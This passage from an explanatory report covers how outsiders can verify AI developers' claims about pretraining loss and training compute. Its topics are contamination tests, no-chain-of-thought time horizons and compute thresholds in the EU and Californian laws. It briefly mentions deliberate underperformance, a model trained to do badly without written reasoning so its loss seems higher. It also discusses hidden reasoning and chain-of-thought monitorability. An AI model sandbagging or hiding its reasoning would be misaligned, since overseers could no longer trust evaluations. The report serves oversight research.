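A differential test takes more preparation. The tester lists the explanations that could produce the same headline result, such as more RL, a new architecture or leaked test questions. They pick one observable that should change if the claim is true and one that should not. For each explanation, they write down how far each observable should move, how large the error is, and when they will measure it, along with which results would count against the claim. Without these written predictions, a tester could see a 5-point gain and decide afterwards that a lower loss would have produced about that much.

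In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao made a prediction that meets most of these requirements. He thought language models would keep struggling to combine facts without a chain of thought. According to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2 hop and 3 hop*, he turned this into a question on the prediction market Manifold. The question was whether, by 2026, a model would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168) without writing out its reasoning. The task, the condition and the deadline are all clear, so the forecast could be proved wrong. But one public question is weak evidence, because a model could pass if the answer was in its training text.

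### The order of benchmark questions

Public benchmarks have the same weakness on a larger scale. A high score may come from ability or from memorization, and the developer usually keeps private the training data that would show which. In *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023) test for memorization from outside by giving a model the same questions in different orders.

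Most benchmarks list their questions in no particular order, so to someone who has never seen the file, every order is equally probable. Statisticians call such a list exchangeable. But a model that trained on the published file may have memorised parts of the sequence, and it will then give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. Both versions contain the same questions, so question difficulty can't explain the gap.

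In the simplest version of the test, the tester shuffles the file m times and counts the shuffles that the model finds more probable than the published order. If there are k of them, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles and k = 0, p is 0.01. For a model that was not trained on the file, the published order is one of 100 random orders, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. This limits false positives to 1%, regardless of the model's size, architecture or other training data.

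The simple version can't produce a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would need an enormous number of shuffles. To avoid this, Oren and colleagues divide the file into blocks of neighbouring questions, usually into 50 blocks, and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published one. They then use a standard t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. If 50 blocks have an average difference of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 3/√50 = 0.42, the t-value is 2.8, and p is about 0.003. This method makes the limit on false positives approximate, but the limit gets more accurate with more blocks.

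To see what the test could detect, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20.2 billion tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They added ten test sets to the training data. Each set had about 500 to 1,500 questions and appeared between one and 100 times.

| Copies in the training text | Test sets | p-values with blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA | 0.16, 0.48, 0.46 |
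| 10 | MNLI, TruthfulQA, Natural Questions | 2 × 10⁻¹¹, 3 × 10⁻¹³, too small to compute |
| 50 or 100 | PIQA and three parts of MMLU | too small to compute |

The test detected every set with ten or more copies and none of the three with one copy. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, it began to detect some sets at two copies, and the researchers estimated the detection threshold at around four copies.

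These results show how strong the evidence from a positive or negative outcome is. Suppose the test catches 90% of files with ten copies and flags 5% of clean ones. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05 = 18 in favour of contamination. A negative result has a ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, which is good evidence against heavy copying. If the test flags little more than 5% of files that the model saw only once, both ratios are close to 1 for those files, and a negative result is almost no evidence against a single exposure.

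Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL on eight public benchmarks and found little sign of widespread contamination. The clearest exception was Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. They advise caution about that result because they ran so many tests. Excluding MMLU, they tested 28 pairs of model and benchmark, and if all were uncontaminated, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 3%.

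They also ran the test on BioMedLM, which was trained only on biomedical literature and can't have seen the benchmarks. Its lowest p-value on the benchmarks other than MMLU was 0.24, so the order of those files isn't unusually easy to predict. MMLU is a collection of many separate exams, and on 14 of its files the test flagged BioMedLM or GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The order of those 14 files therefore probably isn't random. The other 43 files gave combined p-values of 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which the researchers treat as a hint of mild contamination, not proof.

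The test needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which many commercial APIs don't provide. It also detects only copies that keep the published order, so a developer could hide a leak by shuffling the questions before training. Training on reworded questions can raise scores too. Shuo Yang and colleagues showed in November 2023 that a 13-billion-parameter model they had trained on paraphrased test questions matched GPT-4 on several benchmarks. Detecting a single exposure has remained difficult. Michael Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that methods for telling whether a model had trained on a particular text mostly did little better than guessing.

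OpenAI could use the same idea to check whether its held-out code had leaked into its training data. It would have to randomly shuffle the files once and store them in that order. If a model assigned a higher probability to the stored order than to other orders, it probably trained on the test set. But the test would miss a model that had trained on the same code from another folder, and only someone with access to the base models could run it.

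### Answers without written reasoning

The order test works because reordering the questions should affect a model that memorized them differently from one that has the ability to answer them. For pretraining loss, the main rival explanation is RL, so a test needs conditions in which RL helps much less than better pretraining does.

A base model gives a probability for the next token after a single pass through its network, so it has to do any calculation the prediction needs during that pass. If a program lists five prices and then states their total, for example, the model has to add the prices internally to predict the total. Pretraining that lowers the loss on such tokens should therefore improve the model's ability to calculate without writing anything down.

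RL for reasoning usually rewards the final answer after a long chain of thought. The model can use that text as scratch paper, so it can learn to check its work or try another approach without getting better at calculating within a single forward pass. In the first reasoning models, most of the improvement came from longer written reasoning, with a smaller gain at the same length.

Researchers measure this ability as a no-chain-of-thought time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. They measure length by how long a person needs. The usual method, which METR introduced for AI agents, fits a curve of the form

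P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and k is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h = 4 minutes and k = 1, the model solves 73% of two-minute tasks, 50% of four-minute tasks and 27% of eight-minute tasks.

Redwood Research's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* applied this method to easy mathematics problems in December 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself, with its reasoning switched on, estimated the human times, based on a typical participant in the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. If its estimates were all twice the true times, the reported horizon would be twice the true horizon, but the doubling time would not change.

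A broader study by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (nicknamed "Think Fast"), used 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 benchmarks. They estimated that the no-CoT time horizon of frontier models was about three minutes and doubled roughly every year. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a much longer horizon for GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks.

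| Model | Tasks | Horizon without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | easy mathematics | 3.5 minutes |
| Best models up to April 2026 | 43 benchmarks | about 3 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | the same 43 benchmarks | probably 15 to 40 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, tested by the UK AI Security Institute | mathematics only | 30 minutes |

Astra scored close to the maximum on these tasks, so the researchers think its horizon could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Even eight minutes would be a large jump. A horizon of three minutes in April 2026, doubling every year, would have reached about four minutes by September, when Astra came out. The median forecast in "Think Fast" was that horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

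### How closely the horizon follows the loss

The most direct argument for using the horizon as evidence about loss is in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a compilation posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 December. draganover concludes that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought, and that improvements in one consistently lead to improvements in the other. OpenAI has published the relationship between its base models' perplexities and their no-chain-of-thought horizons, and draganover wants every frontier laboratory to do the same.

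A strong correlation between a proxy and the loss across generations of models is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly everything about the models was improving at once. Mowshowitz raised the same objection to OpenAI's claim about mathematics. The periods in which the loss stopped falling are more informative, because a proxy for loss should have stopped improving too.

The almost three years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are such a period. A horizon that doubles every year would grow six- to eightfold in that time. If the horizons of OpenAI's models grew that much, something other than the loss must have raised them, and the loss would explain far less of the horizon than draganover suggests. If the horizons of OpenAI's models stayed nearly flat while other companies' models improved, that would be strong evidence that loss and horizon are connected.

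thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. They would make a good test, because they came out more than a year apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, with their equal losses, would be even better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lets users switch its reasoning off, so a tester could put all three models under the same condition. If 3.7 still did much better than 3.5, the later training must have raised its performance without written reasoning. This would show how large a gain RL alone can produce, which the tester needs to know before interpreting a gain in a newer model.

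Astra's timing fits draganover's claim. OpenAI's loss started falling quickly in 2026, and the horizon made its largest jump that year. But Astra may also have had a new architecture, so the timing alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that the base model of its next release has a much lower loss than the previous base model. Before the release, a tester predicts in writing that the score without written reasoning should rise by 12 points if the claim is true, and by 2 points if the developer only added RL. The error has a standard deviation of 4 points. The tester also commits to running the test within two weeks of release. A gain of 10 points or more will count in favour of the claim, and a gain of 4 or less will count against it.

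The score rises by 10 points. With normally distributed errors, the likelihood ratio is

e^(−(10 − 12)²/(2 × 4²)) / e^(−(10 − 2)²/(2 × 4²)) = e^(1.875) ≈ 6.5

An observer who started at even odds should now give the claim about 87%. One who thought beforehand that it had only a 20% chance should give it about 62%. Other results would have had these effects:

| Gain in points | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim, from even odds |
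|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 7 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 87% |
| 12 | 23 | 96% |

The commitments also determine how often the test will mislead. A gain of 10 or more would occur about 2% of the time if only RL changed, and about 69% of the time if the loss fell. In either case, the gain has a 29% chance of falling between 4 and 10, which the tester has agreed to call inconclusive.

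The second observable can be the score on the same questions with written reasoning. Both explanations predict a gain of 12 points there, so this score alone has a ratio of 1. They differ on how many more points the model earns with written reasoning than without it. That difference should stay about the same if the loss fell and the RL didn't change, and grow by about 10 points if only the RL changed.

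If the score rises by 10 points without written reasoning and by 12 with it, the extra score from written reasoning has grown by only 2. It would be a mistake to treat this as a second piece of evidence with its own ratio of 6.5 and multiply the two ratios to get 42, because the extra is calculated from the score without written reasoning. The comparison is still useful if the two scores share some of their error. For instance, if the latest batch of questions happens to be easy, both scores rise, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that effect.

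If the developer improved both pretraining and RL, the gain from written reasoning may grow even though the loss fell. The score without written reasoning is therefore a better guide to the loss, and the gain mainly reflects what else changed.

### Other routes to the same gain

The 87% holds only if lower loss and more RL are the only possible explanations. At least three other factors could raise the score without written reasoning.

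| Explanation | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning | Where the gain should appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower pretraining loss | rises | rises | most kinds of task |
| More RL on written reasoning | rises slightly | rises | mainly tasks with answers a program can check |
| More internal computation per token at the same loss | rises | rises | mainly tasks with many steps |
| Training on direct answers | rises | changes little | the kinds of task in the training |
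| Leaked test questions | rises | rises | published questions only |

Looped transformers make more internal computation a serious possibility. An ordinary transformer passes its internal representation of the text through each layer once before predicting a token. A looped one repeats some of its layers several times, so it can carry out more steps in sequence without writing anything down. draganover cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer and warns that such changes can further raise what models can do without a chain of thought. Raschka (2026) treats Astra's architecture as a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* and questions whether looping has anything to do with a hidden chain of thought.

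Suppose the observer in the worked example instead starts by giving a 40% probability to a lower loss, 40% to more RL and 20% to a looped architecture, which would also add 12 points but leave the loss unchanged. After a 10-point gain, the probabilities are about 60% for the lower loss, 30% for the looped architecture and 9% for RL. The test makes RL unlikely, but it can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

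Splitting the tasks into two groups would help. The first would contain tasks that need many steps and almost no knowledge, and the second would contain tasks such as recalling obscure facts, which need a lot of knowledge and few steps. Extra loops should help mostly with the first group, whereas a lower loss should help with both. Redwood Research built problems of the first kind by giving the model several tables in which each answer is the key to the next table. With the problem and tables repeated in the prompt, Opus 4.5 followed chains of two and three lookups perfectly and chains of four more than 75% of the time.

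Astra's largest gains were on tasks that need several steps in sequence, including chains of lookups, puzzles and the abstract pattern tests ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. We would expect roughly this pattern from a looped architecture. A fall in loss could also produce it if older models had already done well on tasks that needed only knowledge, leaving Astra less room to improve on them. Astra's horizon is therefore weaker evidence about its loss than the size of the jump suggests.

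Developers could remove some of this uncertainty without publishing their designs. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition from Google DeepMind to propose a measure of how much sequential reasoning an architecture lets a model do without writing it down. Redwood wants companies to be open about how much their architectures allow. If a new model had the same depth as its predecessor, a tester could largely discount extra loops as the explanation for the gain. The tester would still be relying on the company's word, though an inspector could check it against the model's code.

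A developer can also deliberately train a model to answer directly, for example by letting it reason at length, keeping the correct answers, and then training it to give those answers immediately. Customers would like this because short responses are faster and cheaper. The gain should be largest on the kinds of question used in that training, so testers should include new kinds that they haven't published. A developer that wanted its loss to seem higher could train the model to do badly when it can't write out its reasoning.

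Some developers don't let users switch reasoning off. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI:模型智能、性能与价格*, a comparison of OpenAI's models, includes non-reasoning versions of GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna. It lists GPT-5 nano with a "minimal" setting, which may still allow some reasoning. A user can ask a model to answer immediately, but it may reason in text that the API hides. Checking how many tokens the company charges for and how long the answer takes would catch long hidden reasoning but could miss a few dozen tokens.

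The prompt can affect scores even when a tester can switch reasoning off. Redwood Research found that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially improves mathematics scores without a chain of thought. The tester has to fix the number of repeats before the new model comes out and use the same number for its predecessor. Otherwise, the new model's gain could come from a better prompt.

### Calibrating the test on open-weight models

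The 12 points and 2 points in the worked example were invented, and a real test needs measured figures. Open-weight models are the obvious source, because a tester can measure their loss and make them answer without writing any reasoning.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* does a calibration of this kind for the ECI, but with ordinary scores rather than scores that exclude written reasoning. It covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov used a linear fit to predict each model's ECI from its release date and its base model's log-perplexity. He adjusted the log-perplexity for differences between tokenizers and measured it on text newer than any of the models' training data, so none of them could have memorised it.

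The line accounted for 90% of the variation in ECI. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress came from something other than lower perplexity. Most of that was presumably better training after pretraining.

These figures show why a rise in the ECI is such weak evidence about loss. Over six months, a model at the open-weight frontier should gain about 6.7 points if its loss falls at the usual rate, and about 3.5 if its loss doesn't fall at all. If the difference between two scores has an error of 2.5 points, a gain of exactly 6.7 favors the usual fall in loss by a likelihood ratio of only 2.3, which would move even odds to 69%. A test without written reasoning could distinguish the two cases much better, but only if RL raises scores on it as little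 as the worked example assumed.

Researchers could measure that directly by giving one open base model increasing amounts of RL and testing it without written reasoning after each stage. The result would replace the invented 2 points. Giving the same later training to several base models with different losses would provide a measurement to replace the 12 points, and repeating each test would show the size of the error. Testing a looped open-weight model would show how much the architecture adds at a given loss.

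Ivanov's results also bear on Toby Ord's concern about OpenAI's curve, that newer models train on more code and may therefore improve more on code than on other text. Ivanov tried three mixtures of text (code, web pages and a miscellaneous collection). Perplexities on the three were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture hardly affected his estimate. This is more encouraging than Lourie's reversals, in which the choice of validation text changed which training data seemed better. But Ivanov found weaker correlations for some individual datasets, so a tester should calibrate on a broad mixture.

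Calibration can't show what a closed developer did to its own model. If the company trained direct answers far more heavily than any open-weight developer, a 10-point gain could be ordinary for its RL and still have a ratio of 6.5 on the open-weight calibration. The company's best base models may also have lower losses than any open one, so the tester would have to extrapolate beyond the calibration data. Ivanov is unsure whether his estimate applies to closed frontier models, and he is especially doubtful that it would under a limit on perplexity, because companies would then put more effort into every other way of improving their models.

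Even a well-calibrated test would have trouble showing whether a model's loss has crossed a limit, as other proxies do. If a fall of 0.06 in the loss adds 12 points, models at 0.69 and 0.71 would differ by only 4 points, the same as the error. A score equal to the one expected at 0.69 would be about 1.6 times as likely at 0.69 as at 0.71, which would raise the probability of 0.69 from 50% to 62%. To reach a likelihood ratio of 20 between these two losses, the tester would have to average about six independent measurements.

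## Training compute estimated from public information and from power meters

Outsiders can estimate training compute more directly than pretraining loss, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and those chips fill buildings and draw electricity. Several laws therefore define the most advanced models by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number that neural networks use.

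### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and may therefore pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

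California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning and RL towards the total. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report on it, and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. Unlike the EU Act, SB 53 doesn't require developers to announce that a run has crossed the threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses 10²⁶, according to 机器之心. A 2023 federal executive order required companies to report runs of that size to the US government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

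*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed advice on the EU threshold. Outside experts wrote it for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They think a developer usually knows that a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before its final pretraining run begins, because nobody commits that much money without a plan. They recommend that the developer send a first notification when it decides how many chips the run will get, a second when training ends, and a third when the model is final.

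A developer chooses how much compute to use, so it can tell a regulator before a training run crosses a compute threshold. It can only forecast loss, so it can't give the same notice for a loss threshold. Early notice has limited value for judging risk because there is no model to test yet.

### Two ways to count

One method counts the operations that the network itself requires. To process a token, a network performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters, which makes two operations. In training, it then runs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the parameters, and this takes about twice as many operations again. The total is therefore about six per parameter per token:

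training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the EU threshold and well below the Californian one.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical peak speed that they achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If a developer uses 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, the total is about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

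Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its public model database, describes both calculations. Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation. But it used the hardware method for the image model ImageGPT, because OpenAI had published the chip time, about 2,500 days on Nvidia's V100. Assuming 30% utilisation and the chip's 16-bit speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, Epoch estimated 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

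The rule of six is an approximation. Epoch adds up the operations layer by layer for the original 2017 transformer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Applying the rule to all of the model's 213 million parameters gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, which is 38% too high. This is mainly because many of those parameters are in tables used to look up token representations, and a lookup takes almost no arithmetic.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so using its total size can cause a much larger error. Suppose the model in the first example has 2 × 10¹² parameters in total but uses 2 × 10¹¹ for each token. The correct figure is still 1.8 × 10²⁵, but someone who knew only the total size would calculate 1.8 × 10²⁶ and wrongly conclude that the model had crossed California's threshold.

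### How errors decide the side of the threshold

The table shows how much each input in the two examples would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the estimate to cross a threshold.

| Input | Assumed value | Estimate falls below 10²⁵ | Estimate rises above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 2 × 10¹¹ | under 1.1 × 10¹¹ | over 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Training tokens | 1.5 × 10¹³ | under 8.3 × 10¹² | over 8.3 × 10¹³ |
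| Chips | 20,000 | under 3,200 | over 32,000 |
| Days | 90 | under 14.5 | over 145 |
| Peak FLOP per second | 10¹⁵ | under 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | over 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 40% | under 6.4% | over 64% |

Utilisation is the input outsiders most often have to guess, but it can't change the result of the second example by itself. Epoch puts the typical range for large runs at 30% to 50%, which gives 4.7 × 10²⁵ to 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Small errors in several inputs are more of a problem because they multiply. If the developer used 24,000 chips for 108 days at 48% utilisation, each 20% higher than assumed, the total is 1.07 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

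The peak speed also depends on how precisely the chips represent numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. If the developer in the example trained in 8-bit precision at the same utilisation, the count would double to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Epoch makes no adjustment for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. An observer who knew the exact number of chips, days and utilisation could still put the run on the wrong side of the threshold by assuming the wrong precision.

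Epoch gives each estimate one of three confidence labels, which stand for 90% intervals. "Confident" means the true value is probably within a factor of 3 of the estimate, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the labels imply the following for a threshold of 10²⁶.

| Label | Chance that a run estimated at 6.2 × 10²⁵ really exceeded 10²⁶ | Estimate needed to be 95% sure of a crossing |
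|---|---|---|
| Confident | 24% | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Likely | 37% | 10²⁷ |
| Speculative | 41% | 3.1 × 10²⁷ |

Compute estimates often have the widest intervals for the most important models, because their developers publish the least. Epoch uses its GPT-4 estimate as an example of a speculative one, since the estimate relies on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time. Transformer cites leaked data, analysed by the research company SemiAnalysis, which suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16 bits. At 30% to 50% utilisation, the total is between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's threshold and below California's, so the main uncertainty is whether the leak is accurate.

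Extrapolating from a company's earlier models is riskier. Each earlier GPT release had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining. But Epoch concluded that OpenAI had used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Epoch's Josh You estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. OpenAI also needed chips then to serve customers and run experiments.

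When Epoch knows little about the hardware or the network, it can infer compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. The score has the same weakness as a proxy for compute that it has as a proxy for loss. If a developer's methods need only a fifth of the usual compute for a given score, the estimate will be five times too high. Epoch tries to limit this error by fitting the curves to models of similar efficiency, but an outsider has little evidence of how efficient a secretive developer is.

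### Checking what a developer declares

According to Erben and colleagues, regulators have two separate problems: knowing whether a declared figure is accurate and finding runs that nobody declared.

For declared runs, the study recommends that developers report both calculations, along with the number and type of chips, the training time, the expected utilisation and the basic design of the network. A large difference between the two totals would justify an investigation. Suppose a developer reported the two worked examples above for the same run. The operation count of 1.8 × 10²⁵ would mean that the chips achieved only 12% of their peak speed, far below the usual range. The chips might have spent much of the 90 days on other work, or the developer might have left out tokens or parameters.

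Even if the two totals agree, the figure may still be false, because a developer could understate the tokens and the training time by the same proportion. A regulator therefore needs at least one input from someone other than the developer. Erben and colleagues suggest cloud companies, which have records of the work their customers' chips perform. Those records could show the size of a run without revealing the model. But the researchers note that regulators may lack the legal power to demand the records, and that cloud companies may refuse to share them to protect their clients' confidentiality.

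The study proposes that cloud companies verify the identity of large customers to help find undeclared runs, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters and their owners, protect whistleblowers, and look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Most of these measures would need international cooperation, because companies can train a model in one country and sell it in another.

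A register of clusters can sometimes rule out a crossing. Twenty thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at a given numerical precision, would need 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, even at an impossible 100% utilisation. A company that had only those chips, and had them for only 50 days, couldn't have crossed the threshold at that precision. The register can't show that a company with more chips did cross it, because the company may not have used enough of them for one model.

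All these checks also depend on what counts as training. According to the study, the Act's Recital 111 refers to computation for "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities" before deployment. Erben and colleagues propose counting everything that directly contributes to updating the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They report that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training. If another developer spent 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on pretraining and had the same split, its total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. It would cross California's threshold during RL, and an outsider who multiplied parameters by pretraining tokens would miss the crossing.

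### Anthropic's disclosure as a check on outsiders

Developers rarely publish anything that would show how accurate outside estimates are, but on 4 December 2026 Kaplan said that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many considerably less. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added the same day that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's models, and that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification from McCandlish's account that the figures include RL and other post-training.

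One outside estimate for a named Claude model was more than ten times 10²⁶ FLOP. A passage in *my picture of the present in ai*, also on LessWrong, suggests about 10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. It starts from a leading AI company's computing capacity in late 2025, about one to two gigawatts, and assigns 300 megawatts to a single run. That would power about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. Either set would have a combined peak of about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second in 8-bit precision. Three months at 40% utilisation gives about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

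The assumed chip speeds and utilisation are reasonable, and no plausible correction to them would bring the total below 10²⁶. The assumptions about the share of the company's chips used and the length of the run are weaker. If Anthropic had used 100 megawatts for three weeks, the total would be about 10²⁶. The calculation shows how much compute a company of that size could have used, but an observer would need evidence about the actual run to know the real amount.

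The estimate could still be right, because Anthropic said "most" in its disclosure and named no models. If it released 15 models in the year, as many as seven could have exceeded 10²⁶ without making the disclosure false. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Mythos and Fable could still be above that threshold, and he thinks Opus 5.5 probably is. He reads the disclosure as evidence about the smaller Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

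Outsiders who trust Anthropic can therefore conclude that a frontier model no longer needs 10²⁶ FLOP, but they can't calculate the error of any particular estimate. They could have if Anthropic had published a list of models with compute rounded to the nearest factor of two. The company had commercial reasons to disclose less. McCandlish acknowledged that even this much disclosure would hurt it competitively, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

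The disclosure also supports Anthropic's policy position. Anthropic backed SB 53 with the 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has called for 10²⁵. McCandlish says the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient and so more of its models are below the current threshold. This makes the disclosure somewhat more credible, since the rule it supports would regulate more of Anthropic's own models. His comparison with competitors is much weaker evidence, because he also says that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute they use.

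In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold instead, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. They wanted regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they thought the lower threshold would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They expected the threshold to need review twice a year. If several of the most capable models of 2026 are below 10²⁶, their proposed threshold would now miss models they wanted it to include.

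### Why compute says less about capability

Even a perfectly verified compute threshold can select the wrong models. Kaplan argues that most recent gains in capability have come from algorithmic progress, so total training compute is a much worse measure of a model's ability than pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, even with no limit on how fast it does research.

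Suppose better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Soon after that, a model with the same ability would also fall below the EU's threshold. To keep identifying such models, regulators would have to lower the threshold by a factor of three every year. Each cut would also cover more models, and Erben and colleagues warn that regulators can evaluate only a limited number.

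RL weakens the connection in another way, because an operation spent on RL can add more capability than one spent on pretraining. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in capability if their developers divided it differently. RL also makes compute harder to count. The model generates many attempts at each problem, using about two operations per parameter per token, and the developer may discard most of these attempts. A model with 2 × 10¹¹ parameters that generates 10¹³ tokens during RL uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP just to generate them. It is debatable whether the discarded attempts "directly contribute" to updating the parameters, and an outsider can't see how many there were.

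Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, weakens the link between a model's abilities and the compute used in its own training run. In 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but had not released it. According to the report, the company used Opus to generate training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. Customers could then get much of the larger model's benefit from a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

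In a case like this, the total can depend heavily on the accounting rules. Suppose a teacher model with 10¹² parameters took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and then writes 10¹² tokens for a student whose own training takes 3 × 10²⁵. Writing those tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the student's total is 3.2 × 10²⁵ if the regulator counts the writing, which is below California's threshold. If the regulator also counts the teacher's training, the total is 2.3 × 10²⁶, which is above it.

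Other companies can benefit as well. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow closely. Besides distillation, the article cites efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, which let a follower do more with the same compute. The follower also avoids repeating failed experiments, which aren't counted in a finished model's compute.

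This worries backslashN, because many proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring large clusters. One, Plan A, was based on the assumption that companies could safely publish better algorithms because every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. Under the assumptions in the hardware example, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips, while a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200, and far more organisations own clusters of that size.

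Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. He objects to using the total for a single run as a measure of capability. A regulator could instead track all the compute a company devotes to research, which a register of its data centres would partly reveal.

### The rhythm of training at a power meter

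An inspector who can't examine the servers can still measure their electricity. Epoch estimates the power draw of a training cluster as

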